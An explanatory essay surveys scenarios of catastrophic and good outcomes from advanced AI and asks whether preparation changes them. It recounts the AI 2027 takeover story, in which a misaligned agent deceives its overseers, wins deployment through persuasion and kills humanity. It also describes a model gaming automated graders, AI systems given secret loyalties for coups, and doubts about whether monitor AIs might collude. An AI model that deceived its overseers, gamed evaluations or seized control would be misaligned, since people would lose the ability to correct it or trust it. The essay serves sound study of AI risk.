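# Scenarios of good and bad outcomes from advanced AI, and whether preparation decides between them

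## What is meant by advanced AI, outcomes and preparation

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that can do most of the mental work people do, or more. For about sixty years, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have written about what it would bring. Some of the futures they describe end in human extinction, or in a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Others end in long, healthy lives and widely shared wealth, and many are slower and more ordinary than either. The writers disagree about how likely each future is and whether preparation, meaning research, planning and law-making done beforehand, can do much to change which one comes about. Whether preparation can help matters for decisions that governments and companies are already making.

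An outcome here means the lasting condition of the world once advanced AI is in wide use, so a single accident does not count. In 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one) broke into outside companies' computers. Those incidents are evidence about which outcome may be coming, but almost any outcome could still follow from them.

### The main terms

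Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all mental work. An AGI could work like a remote employee, taking over from an accountant, learning the firm's habits in its first weeks and closing the year's books without a colleague checking each step. The same system could do as well in the legal department. Some definitions are looser or stricter than this, which matters when a company announces that AGI has arrived. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that moment. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that test how efficiently a system picks up new skills, but only with supporting software that rival developers could not use. It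 scored 62.7% on the neutral version of the test. The organisers added that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out most of what makes real work messy.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A brilliant mathematical assistant would not qualify either. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, said he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, while working with the company's Claude model. The news site Common Dreams noted that nobody had verified it. Even if the proof is correct, superintelligence would still require a comparable or greater lead in biology, law, persuasion and military planning, all in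 one system or one group of systems.

An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that begins when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a loop in which a company hands much of its coding and experimentation to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner and does still more of the work on the one after it. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). It does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, because each new discovery tends to be harder to make than the last.

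A rough calculation shows how much AI would have to speed up software improvements to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats AI capability as the product of training compute and the software improvements that make a given amount of compute go further. Using growth rates from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, or 2.2 doublings. Software gains of various kinds multiply to about ninefold, or 3.2 doublings, for a total of roughly 5.3. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling that total to 10.7 requires 8.5 doublings from software, about 2.7 times its old pace. Cotra's own range is two to three times.

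Better software in turn requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery P depends on labour L and experimental compute C as P ∝ √(L × C). If C grows no faster than before, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour (2² to 3²). Because the easier discoveries also run out sooner at the higher pace, she raises her guess to about ten times the labour, which she calls very uncertain. Whether progress then keeps accelerating or fades depends on whether the added AI labour grows faster than the remaining discoveries get harder.

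*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates what living through such an explosion would be like by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. In this version, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has about twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The comparison illustrates that technology would speed up, but people would still need as much time to sleep, argue and pass laws. The underlying estimate is open to dispute. It assumes that the computing power available to run AI systems keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year and their efficiency about tenfold, so the number of AI "researchers" that a given stock of models could supply grows 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5% for human research effort.

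Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is a failure to do this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a small present-day example. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model very good at producing whatever an automated grader would score highly, which was often not what the user had wanted. When the task is a spreadsheet, this fault wastes an afternoon. People who worry about alignment fear the same fault in a system that nobody can overrule. Alignment also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since a system that does exactly what its owner intends would do the same for a would-be dictator.

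An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what the future could have been worth. Examples would be an engineered plague that left no survivors, or a world government that used AI police and AI soldiers to make revolt permanently impossible, even if it killed comparatively few people. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people but was not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors rebuilt.

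### Kinds of preparation

Preparation means anything people do before advanced AI arrives to improve the outcome. One kind acts on the AI systems, another on the people who build and use them, and a third on the society around them.

Technical safety research works on the AI systems themselves. Researchers look for training methods that produce the intended behavior, tests that detect when a model behaves well only while it is being watched, and monitors that can stop an agent during a harmful task. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems of their time, do much of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of working weeks the company's staff devoted to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, and grew faster after one of the year's hacking incidents.

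Governance acts on the people, through company policy, law or treaty. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own development work closely by the point at which AI would be doubling the pace of progress. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist and set up a new cabinet-level agency. On treaties, the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian has called for a deal between the US and China to stop training new frontier models.

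Resilience is society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. Examples include hospitals that can run on paper records when their computers fail, and cities with spare power lines and stocks of vaccine. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs a safety start-up, told Common Dreams that he thinks the world is unready for AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, bioterrorism, and loss of control to powerful rogue AI. Spare power lines and vaccines help with the first two dangers, but it is much less clear what they would do about a rogue AI.

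Focused safety work is research and policy work aimed at preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Technical safety research counts only if it has this aim, so work on making a chatbot more polite does not. Some governance counts, such as the superintelligence bill, but a general privacy law does not, even though it may affect the same companies. Most resilience work does not count either, because measures such as a vaccine stockpile are worth having even if nobody ever builds advanced AI. Some cases are borderline. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries so that no small group can monopolise advanced AI. This counts as focused work because permanent dictatorship is one of the catastrophes at issue. The same paper recommends starting early on legal rules for property claims in space, which is preparation for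 advanced AI but hardly focused safety work. The distinction matters because some people who see little point in focused work strongly favour resilience.

### Forecasts, warnings and recommendations

Much of the debate takes the form of scenarios, worked-out accounts of one possible future. Readers often confuse their purposes.

A forecast is a claim about how events will probably go, and the fair test is whether they go that way. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam tests it by comparing the length of task that the original scenario had AI completing by late 2026 with records from inside OpenAI and Google. He concludes that the scenario overestimated the length by more than a hundredfold. His figures are open to dispute, because the AI Futures team measured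 length on a different scale and has since revised its forecasts, but his is the right kind of objection to a forecast.

A warning describes where the present course leads so that people will change it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that humanity might lose control of self-improving AI, that a good future was possible, and that reaching it probably meant departing from the industry's "default path". If companies change course and nothing terrible follows, that will not make Wang wrong. Warnings are therefore hard to judge afterwards, because the outcome can be the same whether a warning was heeded or groundless.

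A recommendation describes a future that its author wants and the steps towards it. Fithian's proposal is a recommendation, so he can make it without thinking a deal with China is likely. Judging it means asking whether the steps are feasible and whether the result would be worth having.

Single documents often mix the three. *AI 2027* has one ending in which the race continues and people lose everything, and another in which developers slow down and the outcome is better. The team said that it aimed for accuracy and was not recommending anything, but readers can easily take the second ending as advice. Readers can also mistake a conditional argument for a prediction, for example by overlooking the "if" when Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds.

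### From 1965 to December 2026

The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He argued that a machine able to surpass any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the essay by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine soon. By 1998, as James Barrat recounts in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that the word "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

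*Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, examines Good's proviso about docility at length. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so an extremely capable system might pursue something worthless, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He also argued that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, because both would help it reach that goal. If the system were far enough ahead of everyone else, people would get no second attempt, so they would have to work out how to control it before they built it. Most later arguments for preparation derive from this one, including many that drop the assumption of a single dominant system.

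The worry then spread from philosophers to the AI industry. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argued that outcomes depend on more than alignment, and listed other problems, from new weapons to the rights of digital minds, that aligned AI might not solve in time. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

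As of December 2026, AI does a real share of the work at the companies that build it, but it falls short of a dependable remote employee. The newest models came out in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to the 10th, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to the 17th. In October, agents inside OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself. Outsiders cannot check that attribution,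 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Naam calculates that if agents must succeed four times in five, they can handle only tasks that would take a person up to about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, and he had adjusted the OpenAI figure upward.

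### The two questions

People who think the outcome doesn't depend on preparation can have opposite reasons. Some expect advanced AI to go tolerably well because companies, courts and customers will correct its faults as they appear, much as they did with earlier technologies. Others think that competition or the nature of the technology has already determined whether the outcome will be good or bad.

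Whether preparation decides the outcome is a separate question from whether focused safety work should have priority now. Someone could believe that preparation entirely decides the outcome and still think that money is better spent on resilience, or that safety research will achieve more in a few years, when stronger systems will be available to study and to help with the research. Someone could also doubt that preparation will make much difference but support focused work now, because even a small chance of averting extinction is worth a great deal of money.

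## The bad outcomes and how each would come about

Most accounts of how advanced AI could end badly follow one of five routes: misaligned AI systems take control, people gradually lose influence, a small group seizes power, great powers go to war, or someone uses AI to kill on a huge scale. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives a slightly different list in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026): misuse, loss of control to AI, concentration of power among a few people, and a shift of world power towards authoritarian states. He adds a "hot mess", in which many lesser problems combine and no single cause stands out, and guesses that this is what will happen if things go badly.

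### Recoverable disasters and permanent losses

A disaster on any of these routes could be terrible and still leave people able to recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides existential catastrophe into three permanent endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but can never regain the capacity for a viable civilisation. Under permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and well off, but they have lost any real influence over where civilisation is heading and have no realistic way to get it back.

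The claim that an AI disaster would be permanent needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that the disaster could happen. A plague that killed billions would still leave survivors, because people live far apart and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what would kill the survivors. Similarly, a collapse that lasts fifty years is not necessarily irreversible, because the society may still rebuild.

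Sienicki and Sienicki write the chance of a permanent loss as a sum:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once a catastrophe has happened. With invented figures of 20% for the catastrophe and 95% for Q, the first term is 20% × 5%, or 1%. The formula only organizes these probabilities, and the paper doesn't estimate any of them. But it shows that resilience matters because it raises Q. It also shows why a count of likely disasters would miss gradual disempowerment, which can belong entirely to the second term.

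### AI takeover

*AI 2027* gives a month-by-month account of how a takeover might happen. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that trains its AI mainly to speed up AI research, so it can stay ahead of its American rivals and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. By March 2027, its Agent-3 programs better than the best humans. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about fifty times human thinking speed, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

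Agent-4 is misaligned because of how OpenBrain trained it. Most of the training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and only a small part aimed at honesty. Where answers were hard to check, the training process could not distinguish honest claims from claims that merely looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 has strong drives to complete tasks and advance AI research, and almost no concern for what people want. It intends to build a successor that serves Agent-4's aims.

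OpenBrain's safety researchers find worrying but circumstantial evidence of this, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. An Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials must decide what to do. The researchers want to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. According to the *AI 2027* team's summary, the US government deploys the AI throughout the armed forces and among policymakers because it performs superbly on tests and China is close behind. The AI uses its skill at planning and persuasion to make the deployment go smoothly, and its opponents lose credibility. The US then builds robots at great speed. In 2029 the two countries sign a peace deal that their AI systems helped to negotiate, but the actual bargain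 is between the systems. By mid-2030, AI kills all humans to make room for more solar panels and data centres, as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* recounts.

People lose the ability to reverse course well before the killing starts, because nobody can switch the AI off once it runs the weapons, the factories and much of the government.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain limits how far copies of Agent-4 can coordinate and brings in outside researchers, who establish that it is misaligned. The company shuts it down and builds less capable systems whose reasoning people can follow. To protect the American lead, the government gives OpenBrain computing power taken from its weaker competitors. People stay in control, and the story closes with a federal world government and the settlement of the solar system.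 *AI 2027* treats slowing down as the better choice but does not endorse many of the other decisions in that branch. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the team's later plan, AI 2040, describe *AI 2027* as ending in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, so on their reading even the hopeful branch ends badly.

The chain could also break earlier. According to *AI 2027*, misalignment would be much easier to notice if the first systems to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly faithful English. A longer lead would also help, because OpenBrain could pause with less risk of losing it. In a later scenario from the same team, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two strong competitors trail OpenBrain by only a month, so even a five-week pause could put it behind.

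Barak finds this story much more realistic than the sudden escape that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but he thinks experience with current models counts against it. He observes that when today's models go wrong, the failure is usually related to the task. They follow the letter of an instruction but miss its point, or break common-sense limits to finish. They generally do not pretend to do one job while secretly pursuing another. If that remains true, developers can use one AI to monitor another without much fear that the two will collude.

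His argument depends on tests that can detect hidden aims, and he accepts that such testing will become harder as models grow more aware of their situation. He also expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI helps build its successors, because only a fine balance would keep it constant. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with enough investment, but says this remains to be seen.

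### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a loss of control that, unlike a takeover, does not require an AI with aims of its own. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and citizens who consent to their rule. Companies need staff and customers. If AI can do the work, fight the wars and produce the wealth, much of this need disappears, and institutions have less reason to do what people want.

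Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI because a competitor has already done so. As more companies follow, the government collects less tax from wages and more from the owners of AI, and pays more attention to those owners. Officials rely on AI to draft rules that few citizens can understand, while AI-made news and entertainment displace work made by people. Each step is sensible for whoever takes it, and none requires a breakthrough or a hostile machine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the worst economic outcome, in which people without work cannot afford to meet their basic needs. Much of the remedy it proposes lies in how society adopts AI and provides for people, because no single system is at fault.

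Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison. Some political scientists argue that rulers who live on oil revenue need less from taxpayers and so give them less say. Norway, however, was a settled democracy before it found oil, and it remains one. If the comparison holds, institutions can keep serving people they no longer need economically, but they have to be strong before that need ends.

The drift is hard to reverse because people lose the means to object as they lose influence. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes public bodies that keep moving their analysts to the latest crisis until nobody can do long-range work or challenge an AI's recommendation. Elections continue but decide little. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with ordinary safeguards. These figures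 are a poor guide to timing because they follow from the equations he chose, and his model leaves out organised resistance.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects mainly that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, neglect resistance. He argues that they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process down. People who lose work or status tend to organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on AI. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because countries differ. The European Union's labour and welfare protections, for example, might absorb some of the shock. Fear of advanced AI could even redirect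 or stop its development before it arrives, a possibility he calls a "social singularity".

Jedlička's examples are good evidence that people would resist, but weaker evidence that they would succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters did win limits on the use of AI, but the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of dependence. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while employers still depend on workers. National differences may not last either, if countries that hand more decisions to AI grow richer and stronger than those that hold back. Jedlička also allows that the gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. His critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but a decline that people resist could have the same outcome.

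Kulveit and colleagues do think people can act, and they call for research to measure how much influence people are losing, for regulation and international coordination, and for ways to strengthen human influence. Organised pressure of the sort Jedlička describes is probably what would persuade governments to adopt these measures.

### Seizure of power by a small group

Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to carry out orders, and coups have failed because too many of them refused. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check. The danger begins when AI can replace soldiers, officials and strategists, and when a few people control it, such as a head of state, a group of generals or the leaders of an AI company.

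They describe several ways to exploit that position. A leader could openly replace troops and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside a developer could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that AI the army had bought in good faith would obey one person during a crisis. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to out-plan anyone who might oppose it. The group would take over the government in the usual ways, by force or by gradually undermining the constitution, but would need far fewer accomplices.

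A coup carried out with AI could last because the new rulers would not need popular support to stay in power. They could rely on machines, which do not desert, and use AI to read every message, which would make it hard to conspire against them. No such coup has happened, so the argument for this scenario is based on what AI may soon be able to do and on how earlier coups failed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would try to prevent coups by training AI to refuse to help with them, auditing it for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions, not just one group, access to the strongest systems. Barak thinks refusals would be a weak defence, because an AI in a classified setting has only the information its operators give it and may not recognise a power grab, and because armed forces will insist on systems that follow predictable rules. He also considers it undemocratic for a company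 to build AI that decides for itself when to defy a government.

Barak would rather strengthen the people who hold governments to account, and he wants legislatures, courts, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong AI too. An AI monitor can read more documents than any human inspector, and a government could let it see far more secrets because its operators can erase its memory afterwards. But legislatures and courts have so far adapted to AI more slowly than the executives they oversee.

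### War between great powers

Two rival states could go to war over AI if both believed that a small lead would decide which of them was safe. In *AI 2027*, American defence officials wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, the source of most American AI chips. A country that is behind, as China is in this scenario, may decide it must act before the gap grows, and the leading country may attack first because it expects this.

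Barak's "hot mess" scenario follows a longer path. Job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the US government panics and bars the public from new models. The most advanced AI now exists only inside companies and security agencies, so foreign governments have to guess what it can do. China begins a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and strikes. Barak compares this to the First World War, which none of the participants intended to become a four-year global conflict.

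Researchers disagree about when the risk would be greatest. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of papers that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania, examines whether the main danger is the ambiguous period before AGI or the speed of the race. If it is the ambiguous period, two sides could go to war over AGI before either has it. The papers also cover whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mostly put destructive power into more hands.

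Even a nuclear war could be recoverable, in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, if the survivors kept enough knowledge and organisation to rebuild. The loss could be permanent if they did not, or if the winner used AI to rule everyone else without opposition.

The obvious way to prevent this is an agreement between the rivals. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* notes that hostile governments have cooperated on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation, and have recently agreed a UN convention on cybercrime. Most of these are easier cases than AI, because countries did not have to give up a technology they thought could win a war. Nuclear arms control is more similar to AI, and inspectors can count missiles. They could also find large data centres, but Barak warns that it is hard to tell research that makes AI safer from research that makes it more capable.

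### Catastrophic misuse

Misuse requires only capable AI and someone who wants to do great harm. It can happen even when the AI works exactly as its developer intended. In *AI 2027*, outside testers retrain a cheap model called Agent-3-mini on biological weapons data and find it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs. The model is hard to misuse while it runs on OpenBrain's computers, so the danger is that terrorists might obtain a copy. They would still need to make a weapon and release it, and the weapon would have to spread faster than governments could respond.

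How much AI helps an attacker depends on the weapon. Barak observes that for nuclear, chemical and radiological weapons, people need knowledge and also materials and equipment, which they have to get without being caught. He worries more about biological weapons because many people may already be able to get the necessary materials. In cybersecurity, he expects AI to favour defenders eventually. Cheap programming would let companies fix bugs without giving up new features, and a small hospital could afford an AI security team that works all night. But attackers may adopt AI sooner, so the early years could be bad.

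He also suggests that if intelligence depends on computing power, and responsible people have most of it, they can usually outwit an attacker. This works better against software attacks than against disease, because even a defender with an excellent vaccine design still has to manufacture the vaccine and deliver it to millions of people.

Society could probably recover from most misuse of AI. For example, engineers can repair a power grid after a cyberattack. An engineered pandemic could be far worse, but to cause extinction it would have to reach even people protected by distance, quarantine or luck.

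A biological attack can still be stopped or contained after an AI has given dangerous advice. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests, and governments can invest in early detection, rapid vaccines and protective equipment. Barak regards a model's refusal to answer as a temporary defence, because freely available models will eventually be able to give the same advice. Monitoring users can also deter people who wouldn't be deterred by the chance of a refusal. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who might risk a refusal from an American model, but would hesitate if the attempt could expose the whole plot.

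### How the routes feed and block one another

One bad outcome can make another more likely. A reader who replied to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that a person who attempts such a coup would also make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotter has to trust AI with the seizure of power and cannot easily use other people to keep it in check. Gradual disempowerment makes a coup easier, since a state that no longer relies on its citizens as soldiers or officials has fewer people who could refuse an order. Fear of war makes an AI takeover more likely, as in the race ending, where competition with China is the main argument for trusting Agent-4.

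Remedies can have the same effect, a worry that runs through Barak's essay. Restricting the strongest AI to governments and approved companies makes misuse harder but leaves a few people with an advantage over everyone else. Releasing it widely reduces that advantage but makes misuse easier. He sees a similar problem with a pause on AI development, although he thinks a verified pause should remain an option. Inspectors would need intrusive powers to enforce it, and the companies in front when it began might stay there, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved the position of the states that had already tested weapons. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* involves the same trade-off, since OpenBrain avoids a takeover partly by absorbing its competitors' computing power.

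Alignment also involves a trade-off, since it prevents AI takeover but would make AI soldiers more dependable in a coup. Disease surveillance and screening DNA orders are easier to support, because they make misuse harder without giving anyone much new power over people.

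## The good outcomes and the futures in between

The best-known account of a good outcome is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Amodei, the head of an AI company. It describes the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, assuming that everything goes right. By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026. Current systems fall short of this, so the period he describes has not begun.

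### Faster medicine and faster growth

Amodei's central prediction is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. Many could have come earlier. CRISPR, a method of editing genes, comes from a bacterial defence that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Amodei concludes that such discoveries are limited mostly by a shortage of ingenuity, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often.

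He doubts that anyone could get a century of progress in a single year, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Cells grow at their own pace, animal studies take months, and some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Clinical trials worry him less. Many are slow because the drug barely works, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines, which worked well, in nine months.

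If Amodei is right, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150 years. He admits that he used no rigorous method to draw up this list. The history of CRISPR is good evidence that some discoveries came late, but weak evidence for a tenfold speed-up, because nobody knows how many more have gone unnoticed.

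He is less confident about the economy. In his "dream scenario", poor countries grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's income per person at the time he wrote in five to ten years, but only ten years fits his numbers. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 a person, 20% growth gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is close to China's level. Population growth would lower both figures.

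Some economists would not call this success. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) belong to the post-growth school, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy nations. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they argue that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have what they need, and that explosive growth would do more environmental damage than greater efficiency could prevent. The income argument has little force in the poor countries Amodei has in mind. The environmental argument applies everywhere, although he expects AI to make clean energy and carbon removal much cheaper.

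Amodei assumes that alignment has worked, but not that peace or freedom will follow. He sees no reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since AI also improves propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain a clear military lead, and to share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. A serious weakness of this plan is that it could provoke a pre-emptive attack.

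He also believes that market forces will deliver many of the benefits without special effort, unless a disaster prevents it, and that people's choices can greatly change the risks. He gives both as reasons to spend more time on the dangers than on the benefits. *AI 2040*, a later plan by the *AI 2027* team, also describes great prosperity.

### Life when nobody needs to work

A world without disease or poverty might still leave people with nothing useful to do. Amodei expects human work to keep its value for a while, because people can concentrate on whatever part of a job AI still does badly, but he thinks AI will eventually be so cheap and capable that this stops being true. He has no firm answer to how people would then make a living, and suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. He worries less about whether people would find meaning, because most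 people are not the best in the world at anything and still enjoy swimming, playing video games and seeing their friends.

Nick Bostrom devotes *Deep Utopia* (2024) to the question. He assumes a "solved world", in which technology is close to its limits, society is well governed, and machines do every job better and more cheaply than people. He calls the loss of paid work shallow redundancy, and people could respond by filling their days with sport, gardening or raising children. But many leisure activities also have a practical purpose. If a pill could make people fit and a device could put knowledge straight into their brains, they would have less reason to exercise or study, which Bostrom calls deep redundancy.

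He thinks people could still feel pleasure, appreciate beauty and do things for their own sake. They could also choose goals that rule out shortcuts, such as reaching a summit on foot rather than by helicopter. Other purposes, such as honouring a family tradition or keeping a promise to a friend, depend on who carries them out.

Bostrom assumes much more than Amodei does, since he sets aside how people would reach such a world. His book therefore gives little guidance on whether preparation is necessary, but it does help readers judge whether that world would be worth the effort of reaching it.

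### Whether survival is enough

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that even a future most people would call wonderful could fall far short of what was possible. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe this century is 80%, and the future people get if they survive is worth 10% of the best they could feasibly achieve. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as feasible if people survive would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill still gives the two goals similar priority, because he thinks reducing the risk of catastrophe is probably easier than improving the far future.

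"No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the series he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, explains how a good future could lose so much. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war, little animal suffering and a restored natural world. Such a society might still own vast numbers of conscious digital minds and treat them much worse than it should. It might let whoever reached other star systems first keep them for good. It might also spend its resources according to a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well. Its citizens might not notice these wrongs, just as people in slave-owning societies often saw nothing wrong with slavery.

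MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that value may work like a product of several factors, so that a serious failure in one ruins the whole. Take ten factors, such as freedom, happiness, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, and suppose that a future reaches 80% on each. Its total value is then

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 (ten times) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11% of the best possible. To reach even half, it would need more than 93% on every factor. The essay makes the same point with five factors that are each equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. A future that beats three quarters of the others scores about 0.034, while one in the top thousandth scores about 0.48.

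Value may not multiply in this way. If a future's value were the average of its factors, ten factors at 80% would make it worth 80%, and success on one could make up for failure on another. The product also depends on how many factors someone divides value into. Twenty factors at 80% multiply to about 1%, so splitting "health" into physical and mental health, each at 80%, would lower a future's score without changing anything in it.

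The essay sets the value of extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, and uses gambles to define the values in between. So a future worth 0.11, or 11%, is exactly as good as a gamble with an 11% chance of the best feasible future and an 89% chance of extinction. Most people would surely prefer a guarantee of the ten-factor world to that gamble, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their view is not intuitively obvious.

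Someone who prefers the guarantee may think that value has a ceiling, so that a common-sense utopia already achieves most of what matters. In one illustration, MacAskill and Moorhouse score such a utopia at 0.8 on two theories with a ceiling and 0.0001 on a theory without one. The last score is so low because a civilisation that stays in one solar system leaves unused almost all of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach. Weighting the three theories equally gives about 0.53, but they warn that other ways of comparing the theories give very different answers.

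They also find problems with the ceiling. If a theory adds up good and bad things separately and caps the good at a low level, suffering throughout one star system out of the 10²² within reach can keep an otherwise perfect universe below half the maximum value. If the theory subtracts the bad from the good before applying the cap, a tiny change in the balance can turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one. So it is hard to construct a neat theory on which a near-best future is easy to reach. But this doesn't show that value multiplies, and someone could reasonably trust their judgement about common-sense utopia more than any of these theories.

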